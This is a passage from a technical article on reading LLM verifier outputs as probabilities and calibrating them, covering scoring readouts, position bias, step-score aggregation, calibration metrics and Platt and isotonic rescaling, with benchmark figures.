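Kwok and colleagues' method, LLM-as-a-Verifier, builds on this formula. The verifier reads a task and two attempts at it, analyses both, and rates each on a 20-level scale where 1 means incorrect, 10 borderline and 20 correct. It writes each level as a letter instead of a number, so that a single token can represent it. The method averages the expected values over several criteria and repeated evaluations, then rescales the result to between 0 and 1.

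As an example, take a response to the coin problem that ends in "0.5". A verifier without the reference answer gets two prompts about it. One asks for "Yes" or "No", and the other asks for a letter on a five-level scale. Suppose it assigns these probabilities to the next token:

| Prompt | Next token | Value φ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or No | "Yes" | – | 0.60 |
| Yes or No | "yes" | – | 0.06 |
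| Yes or No | "No" | – | 0.20 |
| Yes or No | "no" | – | 0.02 |
| Yes or No | anything else | – | 0.12 |
| A to E | A (incorrect) | 0 | 0.10 |
| A to E | B | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| A to E | C (borderline) | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| A to E | D | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| A to E | E (correct) | 1 | 0.50 |

On the first prompt, the raw probability of "Yes" is 0.60. Adding the lower-case forms and dividing by the total for both verdicts gives 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.22) = 0.75. On the second prompt, the expected value is 0.025 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 0.725.

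A judge that reports only the most likely letter would answer E, which is worth 1. It would also answer E for a response with probabilities of 0.40 on A, 0.10 on C and 0.50 on E, even though the expected value is 0.55. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main source of inconsistent judgments. Wang and colleagues found that the expected value was more accurate than the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons.

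Kwok and colleagues tested their method on Terminal-Bench, where AI agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier and counted how often it scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one. This pairwise accuracy rose from 73.1% with one score token to 77.5% with 20. Running the evaluation 16 times instead of once raised it from 74.7% to 77.4%. Scoring on a single criterion gave 75.2% to 76.4%, and combining three criteria gave 78.3%. The tests used only 200 attempts, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

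Much of the gain from a longer scale probably comes from breaking ties. A judge that reports its most likely rating gave both attempts the same score in 26.7% of comparisons, and in 5.5% after averaging 16 evaluations. Using the expected value produced no ties. The average gap between the scores of right and wrong attempts, divided by its standard deviation, rose only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, that increase would account for less than one of the 4.4 points gained in accuracy.

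Two attempts at speeding up a database query show the effect of breaking ties. The successful agent checked its new query against the original on the real database, while the failed one used a modified copy. Over 100 evaluations on a five-level scale, the most likely rating favoured the successful attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. The expected value on the same scale favoured the successful attempt 69 times and the failed one 31 times. With 20 levels, the split was 77 to 23. The expected value does better than breaking the ties at random, but it also replaces some ties with wrong answers.

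Longer scales don't always help. When Wang and colleagues increased the scale from 9 levels to 99 and took the most likely rating, GPT-4o's tie rate rose from 17% to 20%, although a smaller model's fell from 35% to 24%. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found that using the whole distribution usually works better than taking one rating. They also found that the best range of scores changes with the judge and the data set, so developers should test the number of levels for each verifier.

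No readout that uses token probabilities works directly on a model that returns only text, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 do through their public interfaces. Kwok and colleagues worked around this by having GPT-5.5 write the analysis and passing it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose token probabilities they could read. With one evaluation, this gave 80.1% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own ratings from 1 to 10.

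An expected rating is also harder to interpret than a probability of "Yes", because 0.5 can mean either a borderline attempt or a split between high and low ratings, as with the averaged proof grades in DeepSeekMath-V2. The verifier also sees two attempts together, so an attempt's score can depend on which other attempt it is paired with.

### Ranking with the expected score

Such comparative scores are good enough for choosing the best of several attempts. Kwok and colleagues put the difference between two scores through the logistic function used for preference models. Since both scores lie between 0 and 1, the resulting "probability" that one attempt beats the other always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, however clear the difference. They use it as a weight to rank the attempts and choose the one with the highest average.

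Comparing every pair of attempts takes a lot of computation, so the method first compares each attempt with two others, then picks a few leaders and compares the rest only with those. In a test with 20 attempts per Terminal-Bench task, a single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. Choosing an attempt by comparing all pairs raised this to 67.4%, while using a single leader reached 65.8% with about a fifth of the comparisons.

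The gains are smaller when the agents are already strong. With five attempts by GPT-5.5 per task, selection raised success on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5%, while a perfect selector would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, selection raised success from an average of 76.1% to 78.2%, while a perfect selector would have reached 84.4%. These gains are 38% and 25%, respectively, of what a perfect selector would have gained.

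Mathematics gave larger gains. On problems from the AIME, a competition for school students, selection raised accuracy from 71.5% to 90.0%, compared with 83.3% for a judge that rates each solution alone and 86.0% for the pairwise method of *V₁*. On another competition, HMMT, it tied with *V₁* at 73.3%. (Kwok and colleagues also use the score as a training reward.)

### A stated rating

A verifier can write its score as text. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) built the Explanatory Verifier from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. It reads a question and two solutions, reasons about them, and rates each solution from 0 to 10. Dividing the rating by 10 gives a score between 0 and 1. This method doesn't need access to token probabilities, so it works with any model, but the verifier has to write out its reasoning. Garg and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens at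 first and later 16,384.

Ordinary language training does not make a written "7" mean a 70% chance of being right. Before it was trained as a verifier, Qwen3-8B gave high ratings to almost everything. When Garg and colleagues added programming problems to the training, the ratings bunched around 5, which they took as a sign that the problems were too hard for the token limit. They also report that a reward based on squared error often pushes ratings to the ends of the scale, and they used a logarithmic reward instead. Training can bring stated ratings closer to the true chance of being right, but the ratings need testing before anyone treats them as probabilities.

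A stated rating is also one sample from the model's distribution, so a second run may give a different number. Stated ratings often tie. GPT-5.5's ratings from 1 to 10 tied in 10.9% of the Terminal-Bench comparisons, and 5.0% still tied after averaging 16 ratings. Where token probabilities are available, the expected value over the possible final ratings gives more information than the stated rating alone.

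### A trained output head

The last option computes the score directly from the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that represents the text before the model computes its logits. A developer can add a small output layer, or head, that turns the hidden state into a single number z, then convert z to a score with s = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training penalises the verifier by −log s for a correct solution and −log(1 − s) for a wrong one. Preference models also use this formula for s, but here the labels mark whether an answer is right, so s estimates the probability that it is.

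Process reward models commonly work this way. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues replaced the part of the model that predicts tokens with a two-layer head and took a score at the last token of each step, so one pass over a trace scores all its steps.

FuturixAI's decision model, the judge that Agnihotri and Kapoor use, has a more flexible head. It reads a question with up to 255 named options and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. On PPE, a benchmark of model answers with known correctness, the decision model scored a right answer above a wrong one 81% of the time. The language model it was built from did so 71% of the time when Agnihotri and Kapoor read the probabilities of its option letters. Adding a new head to the original model closed only part of the gap, so most of the advantage came from training the network itself.

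Even a single pass takes time and hardware. The decision model ran on a separate graphics processor and took 146 seconds of a 340-second training step to score 256 answers.

Hidden states can contain information about errors that the final "Yes" or "No" loses. Gulati and Wunder trained a small classifier, or probe, on a judge's internal activations and compared it with the probability of "Yes" from the same pass. They then sent the 5% of answers with the lowest scores for review. Across three models and two sets of mathematics problems, the probe's selection contained between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of all the errors. But when they trained the probe on one set and tested it on the other, it always separated right answers from wrong ones less well than a probe trained on the test set's own kind of problem. (The two sets also differed in numerical precision and length limits, so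 the change of problems may not be the only cause.)

A trained head thus depends heavily on its training data. The mix of right and wrong answers in that data also matters. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained their verifiers on equal numbers of each, so a score of 0.5 means the evidence favours neither verdict. If the answer came from a policy that is right only 20% of the time, the probability that it is correct is closer to 0.2.

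### Position bias

Most of these readouts can have position bias, a tendency to favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. The options may be "correct" and "incorrect", or two solutions labelled A and B. Switching their order can change the same response's score.

The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the probabilities for each option. If "correct" gets 0.64 when the prompt lists it first and 0.80 when it comes second, the score is 0.72. This cancels the bias exactly if listing an option first lowers its probability by as much as listing it second raises it. Averaging works best before choosing a winner, because two contradictory verdicts produce a tie even though the averaged probabilities may favour one option.

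How much order affects accuracy depends on the readout. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared accuracy with and without averaging over orders. Without averaging, the judge that used option-letter probabilities lost 5.4 points on PPE and 8.8 on RM-Bench, another test of reward models. The decision model's trained head lost at most 0.8 points.

Asking twice doubles the computation, and long lists of options have too many possible orders to try them all. Agnihotri and Kapoor use only the original order and its reverse. Reversing a list leaves the middle option in place, so some bias can remain. To rank many attempts with fewer comparisons, Kwok and colleagues arrange them in a random circle and compare neighbours. Each attempt appears once as A and once as B, so a general preference for one slot should average out.

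### From step scores to a trace score

A verifier that scores each step still has to give the whole trace one number. Common choices are the minimum, the product, the mean and the last step's score. Suppose a process reward model gives the five steps of trace 1 scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.85 and 0.90, and gives every step of trace 2 a score of 0.75:

| Rule | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Preferred trace |
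|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Product | 0.26 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1 |

The minimum gives trace 1 the lower score because of its one doubtful step. The product scores trace 1 slightly higher, because five moderate doubts about trace 2 reduce the product more than one serious doubt does. The last step's score reflects the doubtful step only if that step affected the verifier's assessment of the ending. With a pass mark of 0.5, trace 1 would pass under two of the four rules and fail under the other two.

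The right way to combine step scores depends on what they mean. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) defines each score as the probability that the step is correct, given that all earlier steps are. The product is then the probability that the entire trace is correct, and the minimum either equals or overstates it. But small errors in the scores build up when multiplied. If a verifier gives each correct step 0.95, a 10-step trace gets 0.60, and the same reasoning split into 20 steps gets 0.36.

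Taking the minimum avoids this build-up. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof, although the mean did slightly better in the paper's tests.

If the scores instead estimate the chance of eventual success, the last one is enough. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that the last score beat both the minimum and the product for a verifier whose training labels were the share of continuations that succeeded. Earlier studies had favoured the minimum, and the paper attributes the difference to these labels. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), the last score worked poorly for a model trained on human judgments of each step and much better for models trained on final outcomes or continuations, which fits that explanation.

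Using only the last score makes a process reward model act like an outcome reward model. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, a process reward model used this way still outperformed a trained outcome reward model, which suggests that training on steps improves the verifier even when the earlier step scores go unused.

Agnihotri and Kapoor avoid combining separate scores by asking the decision model which step contains the first error, with "none" as one of the options. If q is the resulting distribution for a trace of n steps, q(none) estimates the probability that the trace contains no error. They also compute the expected share of steps before the first error:

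progress = q(none) + Σₖ q(step k) × (k − 1)/n

For a five-step trace with probabilities of 0.2 on "none", 0.6 on step 3 and 0.2 on step 5, progress is 0.2 + 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.6. This score gives partial credit for how far the trace got before an error, while the estimated probability that the trace has no errors is only 0.2.

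## Testing whether the score behaves like a probability

All of these readouts produce a number between 0 and 1. To check whether it can be trusted as a probability, a developer needs responses already known to be right or wrong, and measures that compare the scores with those outcomes.

### Calibration and discrimination

A verifier is calibrated if, for every score s that it gives,

Pr(correct | score = s) = s

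If a verifier is calibrated, about 80% of the responses it scores 0.8 are correct. Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct responses from wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score leaves discrimination unchanged but usually ruins calibration.

The table below shows scores from three imaginary verifiers for ten responses, each to a different question. Five of the responses are correct. The inflated verifier ranks the responses in the same order as the original one but gives higher scores. The constant verifier gives every response 0.5, the overall success rate.

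| Response | Correct? | Original | Inflated | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 4 | No | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 6 | No | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 7 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 8 | No | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 9 | No | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | No | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The inflated verifier discriminates without being calibrated, and the constant verifier is calibrated without discriminating at all.

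A real verifier can be better calibrated than another and still be worse at picking correct solutions. Park and colleagues compared two process reward models, ReasonEval and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (released by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues). ReasonEval's scores were fairly well calibrated from the start, while the Qwen model's were far too high. But the Qwen model was much better at choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem. When a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions, a single attempt was right 67.3% of the time. Choosing with the Qwen model raised this to 82.4%, and choosing with ReasonEval lowered it to 53.0%.

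### Four measures

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the responses into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin b it takes the gap between the average score and the share of correct responses, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of responses:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) × |average score in b − share correct in b|

The original verifier's scores fall into three bins. The four responses at 0.9 are right 75% of the time, the two at 0.6 are right 50% of the time, and the four at 0.2 are right 25% of the time. Its ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.10. The result depends on the bins. With a single bin, the overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, and the ECE drops to 0.06.

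The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the score sᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

The original verifier's squared differences add up to 2.12, so its Brier score is 0.212.

Log loss uses logarithms instead of squares:

Log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log sᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − sᵢ)]

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. In the inflated column, response 4 accounts for 44% of the total. A wrong response scored exactly 1 makes the log loss infinite, so a developer with saturated scores has to clip them to slightly above 0 and slightly below 1.

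AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = Pr(s_correct > s_wrong) + ½ Pr(s_correct = s_wrong)

The ten responses make 25 pairs of one correct and one wrong response. The original verifier gets 18.5 of 25 possible points on these pairs, so its AUROC is 0.74. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

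| Measure | Better if | Original | Inflated | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | lower | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Brier score | lower | 0.212 | 0.322 | 0.250 |
| Log loss | lower | 0.632 | 1.044 | 0.693 |
| AUROC | higher | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

### The constant-score trap

The constant verifier has the best ECE of the three, but it is useless as a reward because it makes every advantage zero. Park and colleagues warn that a verifier that collapses this way can still score well on measures based on bins. Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but don't use it to choose between verifiers.

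The Brier score and log loss avoid the trap because they are proper scoring rules, penalties whose expected value is lowest when the score equals the true probability. If a response has probability p of being correct, the expected squared error of a score s is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest at s = p. Not every sensible-looking penalty has this property. Under the plain difference |s − y|, a response with a 70% chance of being right costs 0.42 on average if the verifier scores it 0.7 but only 0.30 if the verifier scores it 1, so the penalty encourages overconfidence.

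The Brier score also combines calibration and discrimination in a way that can be taken apart. When every response in a bin has the same score,

Brier = (average squared calibration gap) − (spread of success rates across bins) + r(1 − r)

where r is the overall success rate and the spread is the variance of the bins' success rates. For the original verifier this is 0.012 − 0.050 + 0.250 = 0.212. The constant verifier has no calibration gap but no spread either, so it scores 0.250. The inflated verifier has the same spread as the original and a calibration term of 0.122, which makes its Brier score worse than the constant's even though its ranking is useful. A simple correction of its scores could remove most of that term, whereas nothing can be recovered from a constant. For this reason a test needs a ranking measure as well as a proper scoring rule.

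Agnihotri and Kapoor's comparison on PPE shows that judges with nearly equal ECE can differ substantially in Brier score and AUROC. After they adjusted each judge's scores with the same 100 labelled answers, the decision model had an ECE of 0.058, a Brier score of 0.184 and an AUROC of 0.809. The judge that read token probabilities from the decision model's base model had an ECE of 0.059, a Brier score of 0.222 and an AUROC of 0.709. About 47% of the answers were correct, so a constant score of 0.47 would have a Brier score of 0.249. The token-probability judge improved on that constant by less than half as much as the decision model did.

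A subtler problem is that a verifier can do well on all four measures without distinguishing right from wrong responses to the same question. Suppose half of the responses answer easy questions, which the policy gets right 90% of the time, and half answer hard ones, which it gets right 10% of the time. A verifier whose score depends only on the question's difficulty gives 0.9 to every response to an easy question and 0.1 to every response to a hard one. Its ECE is zero, its Brier score is 0.09 and its AUROC is 0.90. But GRPO compares responses to the same question, and these all get the same score. A developer who plans to train with GRPO should therefore also compute AUROC within each question that has both right and wrong responses, and average the results.

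### What raw scores look like

A model's raw scores are often far from probabilities. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, and converted its scores to the 0-to-1 scale with the logistic function. On PPE, the converted scores averaged 0.90, although only 47% of the answers were correct, and the ECE was 0.455. Preference scores have an arbitrary zero point, so such an error is to be expected. With an AUROC of 0.708, the scores ranked the answers no worse than the token-probability judge did.

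The other two judges started closer to the truth, but the size of the error depended on the subject. PPE has 1,024 answers in each of five domains:

| Domain | Answers correct | Raw ECE, decision model | Raw ECE, token probabilities | Correct when the decision model gave more than 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 36% | 0.084 | 0.133 | 87% of 128 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 48% | 0.096 | 0.094 | 94% of 224 |
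| Following instructions (IFEval) | 50% | 0.086 | 0.199 | 91% of 197 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 39% | 0.118 | 0.100 | 76% of 49 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 60% | 0.162 | 0.211 | 74% of 487 |

The score behaves least like a probability on code. The decision model gave scores above 0.9 to nearly half of the programs, and about a quarter of those programs were wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the fact that a model that reads a program without running it can't detect the unusual input on which the program fails. A policy trained on these scores would receive almost full reward for many broken programs.

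Raw scores can also rank very well but be badly calibrated. The token-probability judge had an AUROC of 0.940 and an ECE of 0.211 on 16,548 individual steps from ProcessBench.

### What token probabilities miss

Gulati and Wunder compared the probability of "Yes" with their probe of the judge's internal activations. They had each of three open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, solve grade-school problems from GSM8K and harder ones from MATH, then judge its own solutions. Across the six combinations of model and problem set, the probability of "Yes" had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.87, even though 68% to 96% of the scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1.

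The small differences among those crowded scores help separate correct responses from wrong ones. If the judge outputs a sampled "Yes" or "No" instead of the probability, all responses with the same verdict tie, and AUROC becomes the average of the share of correct responses accepted and the share of wrong responses rejected. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, switching to sampled verdicts lowered AUROC from 0.873 to 0.582.

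The probability is also easy to obtain. Commercial interfaces that reveal token probabilities often show only the 20 most likely tokens, but this limit changed AUROC by less than 0.0001. Gulati and Wunder found that the rule for deciding which tokens count as "No" hardly mattered either, even though a careless rule matched 765 tokens in one model's vocabulary, including " November".

The probe had a higher AUROC than the probability of "Yes" in five of the six combinations, by 0.03 to 0.17, and helped most where the judge was weak. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, AUROC rose from 0.696 to 0.865. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K there was no clear difference, with 0.858 for the probe and 0.873 for the probability of "Yes".

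Yet when Gulati and Wunder flagged the lowest-scoring 5% of Qwen2.5's GSM8K answers, the probe caught 40% of all the errors and the token probability only 31%. Two scores with similar AUROCs can differ this much because AUROC covers the whole ranking. If w is the share of responses that are wrong, then

average share of errors caught, over all review budgets = w/2 + (1 − w) × AUROC

Reviewing 80% of the answers therefore counts as much as reviewing 5%. When the scores are used as rewards, a good AUROC also doesn't rule out wrong responses that earn nearly full reward. Counting the errors among the highest scores, as the last column of the domain table does, checks for them directly.

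The probe's advantage depends on having thousands of labelled answers from the same model and task, while the probability of "Yes" needs none. Moving the probe to the other problem set lowered its AUROC by 0.04 to 0.27, and there the plain token probability beat it in five of six cases. It is also unclear whether the probe detects correctness or what the judge believes, since the two usually agree and the training labels therefore can't distinguish them.

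Some of the useful signal comes from surface features of the solution. A detector that used only seven such features, such as length and number of digits, reached an AUROC of 0.77 on Llama's MATH solutions after training on GSM8K, compared with 0.70 for Llama's own probability of "Yes". A verifier that can't beat this kind of detector adds little, and if it relies on the same features, a policy could easily learn to exploit it.

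Gulati and Wunder report no calibration measure for the probe. They trained it with extra copies of examples from the rarer class, which shifts its scores. A developer could therefore use the scores to rank responses, but not as probabilities.

### Measuring overestimation

ECE and the Brier score treat a score that is too high like one that is too low. In training the two can have different consequences, since a score that is too high for wrong responses pays the policy for its mistakes. Park and colleagues therefore also report a positive Brier score, which counts only overestimates:

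Positive Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ max(sᵢ − yᵢ, 0)²

They used it to test process reward models as estimates of eventual success. Six policies each wrote eight traces for every problem in MATH500 and for each of 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Each policy then continued its own traces eight times from every step. They used the share of continuations that ended correctly as y, so y is a fraction rather than 0 or 1. With eight continuations, sampling noise can add as much as 0.03 to the Brier score, which is small compared with most of the errors they found. The table gives the results for the Qwen process reward model before any correction. The last two columns show the positive Brier score divided by the full one.

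| Policy | ECE, MATH500 | ECE, AIME | Squared error from overestimates, MATH500 | Squared error from overestimates, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.236 | 92% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.284 | 87% | 98% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.401 | 85% | 98% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.355 | 84% | 97% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.476 | 71% | 97% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.508 | 71% | 97% |

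Nearly all of the error on the harder problems was overestimation. On MATH500 the scores were furthest off for the two Llama models without R1 training, which were also the weakest policies. On AIME, however, Llama-3.2-1B had the lowest ECE even though it solved only 0.4% of the problems, and R1-Qwen-7B, which solved 14%, had the highest. A plausible reason is that the reasoning models' failed attempts look more convincing than the small model's.

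The ECE for Llama-3.2-1B is also low partly because ECE weights each bin by the number of responses in it. Park and colleagues also report average calibration error, which weights every bin equally. By that measure, the model's error on AIME was 0.492, more than twice its ECE. Evidently, few of its traces received high scores, but those scores were far too high.

Overestimates are costly when a decision depends on the number itself. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a chance C of at least one success is

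N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. For C = 0.99, that is 21 attempts if p is 0.2 but only 2 if p is 0.95. When Park and colleagues used the uncorrected scores to choose N, up to a limit of 64, the method made about one attempt per MATH500 question. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy stayed at 22.8%, although the same reward model could raise it to 47.6% by choosing among 64 attempts.

Reward models that handle images can also overestimate. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, trained a standard process reward model for problems with images and estimated success rates from 16 continuations per step. The model's Brier score averaged 0.209 over four benchmarks, and its positive Brier score, which counts only overestimates, averaged 0.195, so overestimates made up 93% of the squared error.

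Qiao and colleagues also split the error into two parts. Let q₁ be the chance of success for the policy that produced the verifier's training labels, and q₂ the chance for the policy that the verifier now scores. Then

s − q₂ = (s − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

The first bracketed term is the verifier's prediction error, and the second is the difference between the two policies. When the labels came from the original source, errors were centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem and were much larger for a geometry set left out of training. When a weaker, 2-billion-parameter model wrote the continuations, the scores were too high even on familiar problems. In that case, a verifier that had learned its labels perfectly would still overestimate, and more labels from the stronger policy wouldn't help.

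The positive Brier score should be read alongside the full Brier score, because a verifier can lower it by scoring everything low. A verifier that gives every response 0 has a positive Brier score of 0. In the ten-response table, the constant verifier gets 0.125, slightly lower than the more useful original at 0.129, while the inflated verifier gets 0.309. A simpler check is the average score minus the share of correct responses, which is positive when scores are too high on average and negative when they are too low. It is 0.06 for the original verifier and 0.34 for the inflated one.

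### Setting up the test

The developer should sample responses from the policy they intend to train, using the prompts and sampling settings planned for training. They should keep the resulting mix of right and wrong answers, since calibration depends on it. If the score predicts eventual success, the same policy should also generate the continuations.

Labels need more care here than in training, because labeling errors look like verifier errors. Suppose the checking rule rejects 10% of correct answers, a typical rate for mathematics. Among responses that a perfectly calibrated verifier scores 0.8, the rule will mark only 72% as correct, so the verifier will seem overconfident. The MATH labels in Gulati and Wunder's study have this problem because the rule treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. A person or a stronger checker should review at least the responses that the verifier scores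 highly but the rule marks wrong.

The test also needs a rule for counting responses that run out of tokens before reaching an answer. Gulati and Wunder left them out. Counting them as wrong would have raised the error rate for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH from 49.4% to 54.8%. For a training reward, it makes more sense to include them, since the policy will produce them and the verifier will have to score them.

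The number of labels needed depends on the measure. ECE needs especially many, because chance differences within each bin always push it up. A perfectly calibrated verifier whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have an ECE of about 0.10 on 100 responses in ten bins, and about 0.03 on 1,000. A hundred labels can reveal an error like the preference model's 0.455, but distinguishing verifiers whose ECEs differ by 0.02 takes thousands. Estimates are also less precise when the relevant cases are rare. Gemma 3 12B made only 80 errors in 1,319 GSM8K answers, and in the PPE science questions only 49 answers scored above 0.9, so the 76% success rate there has a standard error of about 6 points.

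If the developer uses some of the labels to adjust the scores, the test must use others. Agnihotri and Kapoor split the questions at random into two halves, fitted each judge's adjustment on labelled answers from one half, and tested it on the other. They repeated this 20 times and gave every judge the same labelled answers. The split must be by question because responses to the same question are equally affected by its difficulty and often contain the same mistakes. If responses to one question appeared in both halves, the test would partly measure how closely the adjustment had been fitted to that question.

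Two verifiers being compared should score the same responses. Gulati and Wunder use a paired bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of the difference between their scores. They randomly draw a new test set from the original, with repeats allowed, and recompute the difference, repeating this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. When the test set includes several responses per question, the bootstrap should redraw whole questions rather than individual responses.

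Errors can cancel out in a single overall figure. Suppose a verifier gives every answer 0.5, and the policy is right on 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the overall ECE is zero, even though it is 0.4 within each kind. Developers should therefore break results down by domain and by difficulty, which they can measure as the policy's success rate on each question. For each group, they should report the success rate, average score, Brier score and AUROC. They should compare the Brier score with r(1 − r), which is what a verifier would get by always giving the group's success rate, r. In the PPE mathematics set, 36% of answers were correct, so a verifier with a Brier score of 0.23 would do no better on that measure than one that always gave 0.36.

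## Calibrating the score

If a verifier ranks responses well but scores them too high or too low, the developer can often correct the scores without changing the model. The easiest method is to pass each final score through a simple function fitted on labelled responses. Other methods train the verifier further or combine it with other verifiers.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling converts raw scores to probabilities with a curve that has two parameters, a slope a and a shift b. It takes three steps:

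1. Convert the raw score p to log-odds: L = log(p / (1 − p)). A score of 0.5 becomes 0, higher scores become positive and lower ones negative.
2. Multiply by the slope and add the shift: aL + b.
3. Convert the result back to a probability: r = 1 / (1 + e^−(aL + b)).

A slope below 1 makes the scores less extreme, and a negative shift lowers them all. To find a and b, the developer scores some labelled responses and searches for the values that give the lowest log loss. Agnihotri and Kapoor used 1,024 answers to MATH problems, of which 36% were right. The answers came from four other models, not from the policy that Agnihotri and Kapoor later trained. They kept the two parameters fixed during training.

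The decision model had a fitted slope of 1.036 and a shift of −0.556. A raw score of 0.90 has log-odds of log 9, or 2.197. Multiplying by the slope and adding the shift gives 1.720, which converts back to a probability of 0.85. The judge that reads token probabilities from the decision model's base model had a slope of 0.718 and a shift of −0.799. The same raw score then gives calibrated log-odds of 0.779 and a probability of 0.69.

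| Raw score | Calibrated, decision model | Calibrated, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.085 |
| 0.50 | 0.364 | 0.310 |
| 0.90 | 0.848 | 0.685 |
| 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.924 |

The decision model's slope is close to 1, so its correction mostly multiplies the odds by about 0.57. The token-probability judge also needed its scores made less extreme. An answer is more likely right than wrong only if its raw score is above 0.63 from the decision model, or above 0.75 from the token-probability judge. A developer who used a raw score of 0.5 as the pass mark would accept many answers that are probably wrong.

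Platt scaling also suits preference models, because the shift supplies the zero point that their scores lack. With 100 labelled answers from PPE, it lowered Skywork-Reward-V2's ECE from 0.455 to 0.073.

### What rescaling cannot fix

Temperature scaling is a simpler method with one parameter, a temperature T that divides the log-odds. This is the same as Platt scaling with a slope of 1/T and no shift. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.1 becomes 0.25. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any T, so temperature scaling can't correct a judge when only 36% of the answers it scores at 0.5 are right.

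Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of being right never falls as the score rises, not that it follows a particular curve. It sorts the labelled responses by score and computes the success rate at each score. Wherever a score has a higher success rate than the next score up, it merges the two groups, repeating this until the rates never fall as the score rises. For the inflated verifier in the ten-response example, it maps 0.7, 0.8 and 0.99 to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The original verifier's scores map to the same three values, so both verifiers end up with a Brier score of 0.200, down from 0.322 for the inflated verifier and 0.212 for the original. These figures overstate the benefit, because the same ten responses are used for fitting and testing. With few labels, isotonic regression easily fits chance patterns, so a two-parameter method is often safer.

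None of these methods improves the ranking, because each is monotone, meaning it never places a response above one that had a higher raw score. (Platt scaling is monotone in this sense only if its slope is positive.) AUROC therefore stays the same, except that isotonic regression can change it slightly by creating ties. On the ProcessBench steps, Platt scaling with 100 labelled solutions lowered the token-probability judge's ECE from 0.211 to 0.015, while its AUROC stayed at 0.940.

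A verifier that ranks poorly therefore needs a better model or readout. On PPE, the decision model did better without calibration labels than either the token-probability judge or the preference model did with 1,600. More elaborate fitting also added little. Retraining the decision model's whole output head on 1,600 labels gave a Brier score of 0.178, compared with 0.179 for Platt scaling.

### How far one calibration carries

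A developer would like to calibrate a verifier once and use it in every domain. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether this works by applying the parameters fitted on mathematics answers unchanged to the other four PPE domains. The table gives the ECE before and after. For two domains they also fitted new parameters on 100 labelled answers from the domain itself.

| Domain | Decision model, raw | Decision model, mathematics fit | Decision model, 100 local labels | Token probabilities, raw | Token probabilities, mathematics fit |
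|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (used for the fit) | 0.084 | 0.048 | – | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| Exam questions | 0.096 | 0.074 | – | 0.094 | 0.115 |
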